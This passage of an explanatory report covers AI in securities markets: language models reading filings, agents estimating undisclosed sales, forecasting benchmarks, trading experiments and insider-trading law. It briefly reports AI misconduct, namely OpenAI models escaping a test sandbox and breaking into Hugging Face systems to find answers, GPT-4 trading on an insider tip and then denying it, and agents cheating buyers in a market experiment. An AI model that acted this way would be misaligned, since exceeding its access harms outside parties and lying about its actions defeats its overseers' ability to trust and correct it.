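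Qiang Cheng, one of the researchers behind the outage study, told Lee that if nearly everyone followed a single tool there would "only be one voice in the market". The few people who knew better might struggle to correct the price. He added that large institutions use several competing models, which limits the damage if one fails, although models trained on similar text can still share mistakes. A report from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, argues that language models reduce information asymmetry without eliminating it, and that very fast AI reading may make markets less predictable rather than more efficient.

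### Companies that write for machines

Companies know that software reads their filings. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), by Sean Cao and three colleagues, found that companies whose reports machines download most often avoid words that algorithms count as negative. A retailer might replace "loss" with a phrase that a person would understand but a word-counting program would not recognise. Language models are harder to fool because they read words in context, but managers can adapt to them too, for example by asking a chatbot to rate a draft press release. About two-thirds of the headlines that GPT-4 scored for Lopez-Lira and Tang came from companies' own press releases.

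AI now also helps write financial documents. *Exploring Generative AI in Accounting* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of its use in preparing regulatory filings, recording transactions and generating reports. When one model drafts a document and a similar model rates it, a good rating may reflect the writing more than the business.

Companies may also respond by publishing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models investors whose AI tools sometimes hallucinate, stating something false as if it were in the source. In the model, companies withhold more information as AI does more of the reading, because a hallucination can hide a company's silence, and because investors who know this put less trust in news that is only slightly better than silence.

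For example, suppose a retailer has news that makes its shares worth $98, and that they would trade at $97 if it said nothing. It would normally publish the news. But suppose investors know that one in five AI readings that report such news is a hallucination about a company that stayed silent, and that shares in those silent companies are worth $90 on average. Investors will then pay only 0.8 × $98 + 0.2 × $90 = $96.40, so the retailer does better to say nothing.

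Less disclosure would hurt individual investors most, since public documents are nearly all they have. Funds that buy card records or satellite images could still use them to estimate what a company did not publish. Retailers had already issued fewer forecasts of good news when satellite data became available, so companies change what they disclose when investors' tools improve.

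## 2023 to 2026: AI agents that work out undisclosed facts

The language models in the studies above read whatever an investor or a researcher gave them. An investor can instead have an AI agent find the sources, estimate a figure that a company has not yet published, and place the order.

### From public sources to an order

Suppose a customer asks an agent to estimate the retailer's sales for the quarter that just ended. Outsiders expect about $1,000 million, with a typical error of $40 million. The share will be worth $110 if sales are higher than $1,000 million and $90 if they are lower.

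The agent first collects sources: the last annual report, the results of a supplier that reports earlier, saved copies of the retailer's online prices, and any data the customer has paid for. It notes the date of each one. When it tests its method on earlier quarters, it must leave out everything that appeared after the forecast date, to avoid look-ahead bias.

The customer also has to limit where the agent may look. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers. An agent loosely instructed to find the retailer's sales might similarly return a stolen number instead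 of an inferred one.

Next, the agent turns the sources into a forecast and checks how far similar forecasts missed in the past. Say the sources point to $1,039 million, with a typical error of $30 million. The outsiders' figure contains information too, so the agent weights each figure by one over its squared error:

$$\frac{1000/40^2 + 1039/30^2}{1/40^2 + 1/30^2} \approx 1025$$

The combined forecast is $1,025 million with a typical error of $24 million. In about two-thirds of such quarters, sales would be between $1,001 million and $1,049 million, and the chance that they exceed $1,000 million is about 85%. These figures assume that the two errors are unrelated. If five news articles repeat one remark by the supplier and the agent counts them as five sources, its error range will be too narrow.

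An 85% chance of $110 and a 15% chance of $90 give the share an expected value of $107. If it trades at $100, its price is $7 below that value.

The last step is to decide how many shares to buy. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, each share ordered raises the price by $0.0005, and the best order is half the quantity that would raise the price to the agent's estimate of the share's value, or 7,000 shares. The agent expects to pay $103.50 a share and make $24,500. But it loses $94,500 in the 15% of cases where sales were weak, so a customer who could not survive a few such losses should buy less.

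### Beating the price

If other traders have already read the same sources and the share trades at $106, the best order is 1,000 shares and the expected profit is $500. The gap between the price and the agent's forecast is a seventh as wide, but the profit is one forty-ninth as large because the agent trades fewer shares and earns less on each. The profit is zero at $107, even though the forecast is as good as before.

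The price may also reflect better information than the agent has. A price of $109 implies a 95% chance of strong sales. An agent that trusts its own estimate of 85% would sell 2,000 shares and expect to make $2,000. If 95% is right, the agent would lose $2,000 on average. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to judge whether it has found something that other traders have missed, which may be harder than estimating the sales.

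A forecast can be less accurate than the price and still be useful. Suppose the sales figure implied by the price is typically off by $20 million and the agent's forecast by $24 million. If the errors are unrelated, a weighted average of the two figures is typically off by about $15 million. If the agent has read only what everyone else has read, averaging them doesn't improve accuracy.

### How AI forecasts compare with experts and prices

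Researchers usually grade probability forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 85% scores 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.7225 if it doesn't.

The main ongoing test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, created by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so models cannot have memorised the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others from databases of economic, financial and conflict statistics. The test compares AI forecasts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

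Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters, or about a year of progress, and projected that they would catch up in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had probably already caught up. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

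Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasting, objected in *Not So Fast* that some of the prediction-market questions were really database questions. One example was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate records do much to answer.

A trader has to beat the market price, so matching expert forecasters is not enough. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given. None beat it by more than luck could explain, though one AI system and the median superforecaster came close. With 527 tests, about 26 forecasters without any skill would appear successful by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

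A forecaster can get a good Brier score on questions that have a market price by copying that price, but copying it earns a trader nothing. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) tried to measure only what a forecast adds to the price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, leading models added close to nothing when the market was liquid, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one round of their forecasts was available.

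*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Its system, AIA Forecaster, was less accurate than the prices of heavily traded prediction-market contracts. However, an average of its forecasts and the prices was more accurate than the prices alone, as in the example where the errors were unrelated. Whether a given agent can improve on prices in this way probably depends on how well other traders have already covered the question.

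Older claims that AI had beaten expert forecasters came mostly from backtests, which test a model on events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of such studies, cautions against relying on them because information about the outcomes often leaks in. In one backtest of 177 questions, the AI scored 0.0934 against a human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after researchers had adjusted its probabilities. Its unadjusted score was 0.0999. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores models against prices on the prediction market Polymarket, groups questions by their timing relative to the date when each model's training text ends.

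There is much less evidence on how well AI agents work out undisclosed company facts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* points out that earlier evaluations used mixed sets of unrelated questions, so an average score can hide that a model forecasts elections well and retail sales poorly. Mergers allow a more focused test because share prices imply a probability that the deal will close. If a bidder offers $50 for a share that would fall to $30 without the deal, a price of $45 implies a 75% chance of closing, ignoring the time investors have to wait. To be useful, a model must be able to tell when the implied probability is wrong.

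The benchmark results above are very weak evidence of whether agents can work out undisclosed earnings or drug approvals. In a convincing test, an agent would record forecasts for hundreds of companies before they reported, and researchers would then check whether the forecasts predicted how the shares moved on results day.

### What better reading cannot settle

How accurately an agent can infer a fact also depends on the kind of fact. The retailer's sales for a closed quarter are fixed and left traces in suppliers' orders, card payments and car parks, so more sources bring the agent closer to the answer. If it had four independent sets of evidence, each with a typical error of $30 million, its combined error would fall from $24 million to about $14 million.

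A dividend cut next month is different, because the retailer's board has not yet decided whether to make one. An agent can only estimate the chance of a cut, perhaps at 70%, from how this board behaved in earlier downturns. The estimate can also change the outcome. If traders sell on it and the share price drops, the directors may keep the dividend to reassure investors.

A warehouse fire leaves no traces before it happens, so an AI agent cannot predict which day it will occur. Like an insurer, the agent can only estimate how often such fires happen.

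Many events that traders care about involve both undisclosed facts and decisions not yet made. A drug's trial results are a fact in the company's files before it publishes them, but the regulator has yet to decide whether to approve the drug. A takeover is undecided at first and becomes a fact once the bidder has chosen its target, which is why Vincent Chiarella could deduce the targets' names from draft announcements.

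Forecasts of undecided events should score worse even when they are as good as possible. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will have an average Brier score of 0.21, compared with about 0.13 for one who correctly gives events an 85% chance. A poor average score on board decisions may therefore reflect how hard the decisions are to predict rather than a weakness in the model.

### Whether agents can learn from each other's trades

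The evidence so far concerns single forecasters, but a market price combines what many traders know. If one agent can estimate the retailer's shop sales and another its online sales, each has to infer what the other has found from the other's trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether agents can do this.

In each simulated market, three AI agents traded a contract that paid £1 or nothing depending on a company's profits. Three facts determined the payout, such as whether sales in country A had exceeded one million. Each agent knew some of the facts, and together they knew enough to be certain of the payout. An automatic dealer set prices by formula and was always willing to trade.

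In the easiest version, the contract paid if sales were high in at least two of the three countries. The first agent knew that country A's sales were high, which made the chance of a payout 75% and should have moved the price to £0.75. The second agent knew that country B's sales were high. It could infer from the price that country A's were high too, since low sales there would have put the price at £0.25. The contract was therefore certain to pay.

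In the hardest version, the contract paid only if sales were high in exactly two of three countries, and each agent knew the sales figures for two of them. Sales were high in all three countries, A, B and C, so the contract was worthless. The first agent knew that sales were high in B and C but did not know about A, so it should have set the price at £0.50. The second knew about A and C, and should have left the price unchanged.

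The third agent knew that A and B were high, and could have worked out C by considering what would have happened if C were low. The second agent would then have seen that A was high and C was low. It would also have known from the first agent's price that B and C were not both low, because that would have led to a price of zero. It would therefore have concluded that B was high and raised the price to £1. The second agent did not do so, so C must have been high and the contract worthless.

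Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the typical market, the probability given to the right outcome was nearly 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in the third and 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. About 1% of markets in the easiest version ended with the wrong answer rated almost certain, compared with more than 19% in the hardest.

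Letting the agents talk to each other, telling them to plan ahead and giving them more rounds made no detectable difference. In 99% of markets, the agents withheld information from their public comments that was in their private notes. Results were no better in another 1,728 markets in which the agents first received a summary of the earlier results.

In April, Galanis added 576 markets with three of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they tended to leave the price near 50% instead of being confidently wrong. Stronger models have come out since and may do better in the hardest version.

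People do not do much better on this kind of puzzle. Galanis cites an experiment in which only 22% of people could reason four levels deep about other people's reasoning, and a review of 664 laboratory markets in which prices reflected less than half of traders' private information. Agents might therefore combine simple scattered facts as well as people do, while more complicated combinations remain available to whoever can solve them.

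More capable models earned more in the experiment, and each agent earned less when the others were more capable, as Shimao's theory of competition among traders with strong AI would predict. The market had no noise traders, though, so the agents' profits came from the automatic dealer, which could lose up to about £69 if the price started at £0.50. The experiment can't show how much ordinary investors would lose to such agents.

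Brunnermeier distinguishes information asymmetry from what he calls asymmetric understanding, where one side acts on concepts that the other cannot follow. A dealer who sees heavy buying of the retailer's shares can usually imagine the reason. If the buyer is an agent responding to a pattern that no person could describe, the dealer may not know what to infer, and prices become harder to interpret. Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative scenario to prepare for, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

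### Sellers who know more than buyers

Agents may do worse still when the better-informed side gains by misleading the other. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied this outside securities trading, in a market for expert services such as repairs or medical care. Four GPT-5.1 agents sold treatments to four others. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A buyer whose problem was fixed gained 10 minus the price.

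In one version, buyers could see which treatment they had received. A seller who charged 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earned 1 either way and had no reason to cheat, so buyers would gain 5 on average. A seller who charged 3 and 6 looked cheaper but earned nothing on the expensive treatment, so that seller would always sell the cheap one and buyers would gain only 2 on average.

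The buying agents mostly focused on low prices and ignored what they could infer from them about the seller's motives. When the agents met only once, most markets broke down because buyers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and buyers came in, but sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about fairness or the buyers' welfare. Letting buyers see the treatment or remember dishonest sellers did not reliably help, although such measures often help in experiments with people. A rule that forced sellers to fix the buyer's problem stopped the cheating.

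Someone buying a share faces a similar question about why the seller wants to sell. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the dealer can stay in business only by considering why others want to trade. An agent that buys because a share looks cheap, without considering who might be selling and why, would lose money to the finance chief's friends. The experiment used a single model and no financial assets, so it is more a reason to test trading agents for this weakness than evidence that they have it.

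### Agents in ordinary accounts

Individual investors can now run such agents. On May 27, 2026, the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect AI agents of their choice to a separate account, where an agent can spend only what the customer deposits. At first the agents could trade only shares. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that the broker Public had started a similar service in March and that SoFi and the crypto exchange Coinbase followed in June. Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks* suggested that the tools would help ordinary customers compete more closely with institutions.

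By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had agent accounts, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Robinhood also announced agents inside its own app, which by default ask the customer to approve each trade, and subscriptions to outside data. One planned subscription offers satellite imagery for $10 a month. A fund used to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for car counts, although the two products may differ greatly in quality.

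Cheap data can help other investors even if its buyers earn little from it. In the earlier model with no insider, suppose 1,000 customers buy the same estimate of the retailer's value, with a reliability of 0.5. Each expects to make about $2.23 a quarter from it. A $30 quarterly subscription would pay for itself only if it covered at least 14 such companies, and each customer would have to place orders worth about $32,000. Noise traders would lose about $2,200 in total, compared with about $35,400 if a single fund had the estimate.

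Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) takes the same view of the customers' prospects and notes that most people who trade individual shares already lose money or do worse than the market. An agent may help them avoid bad trades, but it may also encourage them to trade more often and pay the spread each time.

Robinhood's terms put the risk on the customer. The company does not supervise or audit the agents, and warns that they can misread instructions or act on outdated information. On June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about such services. They asked whether brokers keep their usual duties when a customer's agent places the order, when an agent's developer would have to register as an investment adviser, and whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on false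 or planted information. They also asked about many agents making the same trade at once. They requested answers by July 31, and no public reply had appeared by mid-August. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, were still developing their approach to AI.

Professional traders are less eager to hand over control. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (November 2026), they cite the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of relationships between people. But in Ang's *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026), Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto analytics company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. Both sides have an interest in their forecast, since the traders' jobs are at stake and Nansen's business is crypto data.

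### Prediction markets

Trading shares is an imperfect way to profit from an estimate of a company's sales, because the share price also responds to profit margins, forecasts and market sentiment. Car counts, for example, predicted retailers' sales much better than their share prices. Prediction markets avoid this problem by letting people trade on the sales figure itself. Robinhood announced in September that it would offer contracts on companies' key figures.

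Suppose a contract pays $1 if the retailer's sales exceed $1,000 million and trades at 50 cents. An agent that correctly puts the chance at 85% expects to make 35 cents, a return of 70%, compared with 7% on the share. A friend of the finance chief who knew that sales had passed that level would make 100%, and so could anyone in the accounts department with a small stake.

If one order in five comes from someone who knows the sales figure, a purchase raises the chance of a strong quarter to 60%, so a dealer would have to ask 60 cents for the contract and bid 40 cents. That spread is 40% of the contract's price, while the same informed trading produces a spread of only 4% on the share. Uninformed customers therefore pay much more per dollar traded on the contract than on the share.

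Prediction markets can still be accurate. Galanis cites research finding that prices on Kalshi, a US prediction market, forecast inflation and economic growth at least as well as professionals do. He also cites a study in which Bossaerts and colleagues identified informed traders from their trading patterns. These traders were a small minority, and only they earned the profits expected of informed traders. Markets that included them forecast better. As in Kyle's model, the traders who made the market more accurate also caused everyone else's losses.

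In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket account made roughly $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before US forces captured him. The bets alone could not show whether the account's owner had been told about the operation or had guessed. US Representative Ritchie Torres of New York responded with a bill to stop federal officials from trading such contracts on undisclosed information.

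Such a rule depends on knowing who placed the bet and what they had access to. As agents get better at inference, a well-timed bet becomes weaker evidence of a leak, because more outsiders could have worked out the answer. An insider could also connect an agent to the account and claim that the agent worked out the answer from public sources. A dated log of what the agent read would help an honest trader rebut suspicion, but only if an insider could not have typed the secret into the agent's instructions and deleted it afterwards.

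## 2015 to 2026: Applying fairness rules to inferred facts

US and European law both let an outsider trade on a conclusion drawn from lawful sources, so the legality of trading on an AI estimate depends mainly on the estimate's inputs. A firm can easily check the inputs of an analyst who works from a folder of annual reports, but checking is harder for an agent that has searched thousands of web pages, bought data from several vendors and used a model that also holds other departments' files.

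According to Michael, Griswold and colleagues in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, no reported case had concerned insider trading by or through an AI model as of July 2026. Since 2015, however, courts and regulators have dealt with cases involving misused card records, a dishonest data vendor, trading in a related company and a poorly secured database. These cases suggest how the law would treat AI.

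Suppose a fund buys the retailer's shares because its AI system estimates an 85% chance of a strong quarter. The table shows the likely result for four sets of inputs.

| What the AI system used | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Lawful | Lawful, as research on publicly available data |
| Card records from a vendor entitled to sell them | Lawful | Lawful if anyone can buy them, doubtful if one fund has sole rights |
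| Card records used in breach of a confidentiality promise | Unlawful for whoever broke the promise, and for a buyer who knew | Unlawful for anyone who knew or should have known |
| A confidential takeover file inside the model | Unlawful if staff knew the model could use it; a broker or adviser may also answer for weak controls | Presumed unlawful; a defence based on precautions is untested |

### Public sources only

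The US result follows from *Chiarella* and *Dirks*, because the fund owes the retailer's shareholders no duty and has deceived nobody. The European result takes an extra step, because an AI system's own estimate can fit the Market Abuse Regulation's definition of inside information (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*). The estimate is not public, and it would move the price if it were.

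The estimate is lawful because Recital 28, in the regulation's preamble, exempts research on public data. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as an article would, so Poelzig and Dittrich recommend, in a summary of their paper, moving the exemption into the regulation's main text.

Under European law, data count as publicly available if a member of the public could obtain them without infringing anyone's privacy, property or confidentiality. The UK regulator's handbook gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and phones a broker to sell the owner's shares. Data can qualify even if few investors can afford to process them. Dataminr, a US AI company, reportedly detected the Volkswagen emissions scandal from Twitter messages three days before the market reacted, and the exemption would cover a trade on that finding.

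An agent that breaks into a private computer system loses the protection of Recital 28, because the data it takes are not publicly available. US law is less clear, since Section 10(b) prohibits deception rather than theft. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), the Second Circuit considered a trader accused of hacking into a computer to see a company's earnings early. The court held that a hacker who pretends to be someone else commits deception, but it doubted that merely exploiting a weakness in the code is deceptive. An agent that finds a software flaw, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, might therefore avoid insider-trading liability, although the intrusion could still break computer-crime laws.

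### Card records, bought and misused

Michael and colleagues include credit-card spending data among the materials that analysts may combine under the mosaic theory. The data must not be material by themselves or carry a restriction that would make trading improper. A very large set of card records might predict a retailer's sales so well that it is material on its own. The mosaic theory would then not help a fund that traded on the records. The fund would have to rely on there being no breach, which means that the vendor had the right to sell the records and the fund kept to the terms of its licence.

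Exclusive sales are harder to defend in Europe than in the United States. A US vendor that sells its records to only one fund deceives nobody. But Poelzig and Dittrich defend the European exemption partly by arguing that vendors offer alternative data to everyone. If one fund buys sole rights, no other investor can lawfully obtain the records, and that argument becomes much weaker.

In the Capital One case, two of the bank's fraud investigators, Bonan Huang and Nan Huang, used the same kind of data without permission. In January 2015 the SEC accused them of searching the bank's card records for sales at at least 170 listed companies, mostly retailers, and trading before the results came out. They turned about $147,300 into more than $2.8 million in three years. A jury found them liable in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the verdict the next year.

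The Huangs argued that the bank's records covered only a few percent of each company's sales and so could not be material. The courts left that question to the jury, which had heard evidence that the records predicted revenue. An incomplete and noisy sample can therefore be material. But the verdict depended on the Huangs' duty to their employer. A hedge fund that bought the same records with the bank's consent could have made the same trades lawfully, and the people on the other side of those trades would have lost just as much.

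In 2021, the SEC brought its first case against a seller of alternative data, App Annie. The company collected download and revenue figures from companies that make apps, and sold estimates of how apps were performing. It promised the app companies that it would use their figures only in anonymous, aggregated form, as inputs to a statistical model. According to the SEC's order, staff used the raw confidential figures from late 2014 to mid-2018 to correct the model's estimates, which made the estimates more valuable to trading firms. App Annie also assured those firms that it had controls against misuse. The company and its former chief executive, Bertrand Schmitt, paid more than $10 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

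The SEC did not charge the trading firms that bought the estimates. Under US law, such a buyer risks liability mainly if it knew about the breach or deliberately avoided finding out. The European test also covers a buyer who ought to have known, so it gives funds more reason to question a vendor whose estimates are suspiciously good.

Agents make this checking harder because they can acquire ten data sets in an afternoon, and one of the licences may forbid trading on the contents. Michael and colleagues advise firms to record the source of each restricted data set, the limits on its use, the securities it affects, who may see it and when it arrived. The arrival date matters because old information is less likely to be material.

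### A deal file inside the model

Suppose an investment bank is advising a company that plans to buy the retailer. The bankers load the deal documents into an AI system that the bank's traders also use. A trader who has never seen those documents then asks which retailers look cheap, and the system ranks this one first, citing only public information.

How the system stores the file determines whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. If the documents sit in a searchable archive, the bank's logs can record whether the system opened them before answering. If the bank trained the model on them, their influence is spread across the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and no log separates it from the influence of the other training data. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* adds that a model can keep using patterns from such data months later, after the information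 is out of date.

Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look at the people around a model, so US courts would not need to decide whether the model itself can know something. An employee who loads the file while knowing that traders use the system may have the knowledge that the law requires, and a court may attribute it to the bank. If nobody knew, there is probably no insider trading. But brokers and investment advisers must also maintain reasonable controls against the misuse of inside information, and they can break that rule even if nobody trades.

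The SEC enforced this duty against Virtu, a firm that executes trades for large investors and also trades for itself. In 2018 and 2019, according to the SEC, employees could see customers' completed orders in detail through a shared login, although Virtu told the public that it had strict barriers. Such records help a trader tell informed orders from noise. The SEC sued in September 2023. Gesmer Updegrove describes the outcome as a 2023 settlement with an injunction and a $2.5 million penalty, but the SEC release it cites is dated December 3, 2025.

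Every trader who used a model trained on those order records could have gained some of their value without anyone logging in to the database. The SEC has not yet argued that training a model on restricted data is itself a misuse.

### Trading in a different company

The bank in this example could stop the system from recommending the retailer's shares until the deal becomes public. The system might still recommend a similar retailer, whose shares are likely to rise when investors wonder which company will be bought next. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and the SEC has taken one such case to a jury.

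In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his company. He then bought options on Incyte, a mid-sized drug company. Incyte's shares rose by about 8% when the deal became public, according to Thomson Reuters' *Shadow Trading* (2025). A jury found Panuwat liable in 2024, and the court fined him $321,197.40, three times his profit and the maximum allowed. The trial judge had reasoned that the two companies were in the same niche of the drug industry, so news about one could be material to the other.

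The duty Panuwat breached came mainly from Medivation's policy. It barred employees with inside information from trading in other listed companies, "including" significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says that this list is complete and that Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers, fits none of its categories. The trial judge read "including" as introducing examples. The SEC also argued that Medivation had entrusted Panuwat with its secrets, which would create a duty whatever the policy said.

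The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on June 11, 2026, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and said that an incorrect jury instruction would require a new trial. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen suggested that evidence of competition between the two companies could be enough to uphold the verdict. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that the court will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory if it upholds the verdict.

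The ruling matters for AI because a model can easily find companies whose shares tend to move with a takeover target's. If the duty comes from written policies, a firm can read its contracts and program the limits into the system. If it comes from being entrusted with a secret, the duty may cover any trade the system derives from the file. Michael and colleagues warn that confidentiality agreements may already forbid using deal information for any financial gain.

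### How an AI report could serve as a defence

Suppose the finance chief's friend hears that sales were strong, asks a chatbot to analyse the retailer, and buys after reading its persuasive case for doing so. At trial, the friend produces the chatbot's report and says it was the reason for the trade. Axelrod and Engelmyer argue in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that this could create reasonable doubt in some US courts.

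The law forbids trading "on the basis of" inside information, and the courts disagree about what that means. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the Second Circuit required only that a defendant knowingly possessed the information when trading. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit required proof that the trader had used it, though it allowed a strong inference of use from possession, which the trader could rebut. The Ninth Circuit also required use in *United States v. Smith* (1998), but refused to apply the inference in a criminal case.

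| Standard | What the government must prove | Value of the chatbot's report |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing possession | The friend knew the sales figure when buying | Almost none |
| Use, in a civil case under *Adler* | The friend bought because of the figure, which the court infers unless the friend rebuts it | Some, as rebuttal |
| Use, in a criminal case under *Smith* | The friend bought because of the figure, beyond reasonable doubt | Possibly decisive |

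The SEC tried to settle the matter in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, which treats awareness of the information as enough. Some appeals courts have continued to require proof that the trader used the information, without mentioning the rule. Courts now have more freedom to require this because the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024. Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* notes that the trial court in the Panuwat case found that judges within the Ninth Circuit disagreed about which standard applied.

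The chatbot's report is weaker evidence than it looks, because the friend can keep asking until the answer is favourable. If a system with no useful information recommends buying half the time, and each rewording of the question gets an independent answer, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one recommendation to buy. Prosecutors would therefore want the whole history of questions as well as the report.

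The size of the order is another clue. In the earlier Kyle model example, the best order is 7,000 shares for an investor who accepts an AI estimate of $107 and 10,000 for one who knows the share is worth $110. Real investors differ too much in wealth and caution for order size alone to prove anything, but if someone who rarely trades placed an order far larger than the report could justify, that would undermine the defence.

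The mosaic theory is unlikely to protect the friend, who received the material fact itself. Raj Rajaratnam and at least two other well-known defendants have tried this defense and failed.

### Who answers for an autonomous trade

In Europe, the opacity of AI works against the defendant. Under the *Spector* presumption, a trader who possessed inside information is presumed to have used it. The trader can rebut this only by explaining how the trading decision came about, which the user of a complex neural network usually can't do. Poelzig and Dittrich warn that this could effectively rule out the most powerful systems, whose users could never be sure what information the systems had taken in.

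Poelzig and Dittrich argue that an AI system cannot break the rule itself because it is not a legal person. Its trades belong to the person or company that runs it, just as an employee's trades belong to an employer. Possession is a harder question, because European lawyers normally equate it with knowledge, and a person may never have looked at what the system read. Poelzig and Dittrich reply that the relevant paragraph of the regulation refers to possessing information and, unlike a later paragraph, does not mention knowing. They conclude that the user possesses whatever the system took in as input, but not information that it could have found and did not process.

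To avoid punishing careful users, Poelzig and Dittrich propose a defence they call compliance by design. The regulation already protects a company whose employee trades on inside information if the company had effective barriers against it. They would extend this protection to companies and individuals whose AI systems trade on inside information despite reasonable technical precautions, such as limits on the files and servers the systems can reach. No court has yet adopted the idea, which stretches a rule written for human employees.

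Much would depend on what counts as reasonable. In a 2023 experiment, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to act as a stock trader and make profits, but not to trade on inside information. When it received a tip about an imminent takeover, it bought the target's shares, and when asked, it denied having used the tip. Newer models may behave better, but Michael and colleagues conclude that written instructions may not be enough. They suggest separating and encrypting restricted data and having people review the output.

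The EU's AI Act does not classify securities trading as high-risk, because lawmakers thought that financial rules already covered it. For trading systems, the Act requires only that the people who use them understand AI well enough. But those financial rules were written on the assumption that trading programs follow fixed instructions, such as selling when a share falls below €50. Poelzig and Dittrich suggest borrowing some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human supervision.

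### Leaving the duty test alone

The US duty test is worth keeping because it gives sensible answers in all the retailer cases. Traders can know in advance whether they may act, because the test depends on how they got their information. A rule based on the accuracy of their conclusions would be much harder to apply. If trading on an estimate with an 85% chance of being right were lawful but trading on one with a 95% chance were not, a fund would have to stop once its model became too accurate. Poelzig and Dittrich also judge existing European law robust enough for the main risks of autonomous trading.

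But the duty test protects the owner of a secret, not the person on the other side of the trade. In the earlier model, noise traders lost almost as much to one outsider with a 90% reliable estimate as to an insider who knew the exact value. As estimates improve, more of noise traders' losses come from conduct that the test permits. Manabat separately objects that existing duties only arguably cover the risks of AI systems that act beyond their instructions, and that no statute or SEC rule deals specifically with AI and insider trading. Requiring firms to keep better controls can fill that gap without changing the test.

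### Equal access to data or models

Noise traders lose less when informed traders compete, so a regulator might require vendors to sell to every customer at the same price. US law already requires stock exchanges to offer their trading data on fair and reasonable terms. In 2013, a financial news company stopped selling some traders a two-second head start on a consumer survey after New York's attorney general began investigating.

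Ending exclusive sales would achieve little by itself. In the earlier example with no insider and an estimate that is 90% reliable, noise traders lose about $47,400 a quarter if one fund buys the estimate and $44,700 if two do. Their losses fall substantially only if many funds buy, and then the vendor may no longer cover its costs. A vendor can collect at most what its subscribers earn from the estimate, which is $27,300 in total with ten subscribers and $9,400 with 100. If counting the retailer's customers costs $20,000 a quarter, the vendor can cover that with ten subscribers but not with 100. This is a new form of Grossman and Stiglitz's problem, since a rule that spreads the information widely enough removes the incentive to produce it.

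A sharing rule is better suited to data that a vendor would collect anyway. Card records are a by-product of payments, so they would still exist if access were wider. Collecting satellite images of car parks and counting the cars costs money, and vendors might stop doing it under a sharing rule.

Equal access to models is probably less urgent, because anyone can already rent a strong one. The hedge funds that gained most from generative AI were large firms with their own data and engineers, which a rule on access to models would not give to anyone else. Zhu's doubts about free satellite data also apply here, since many individuals would not know how to use what they were given.

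### Faster disclosure, and the US move towards less

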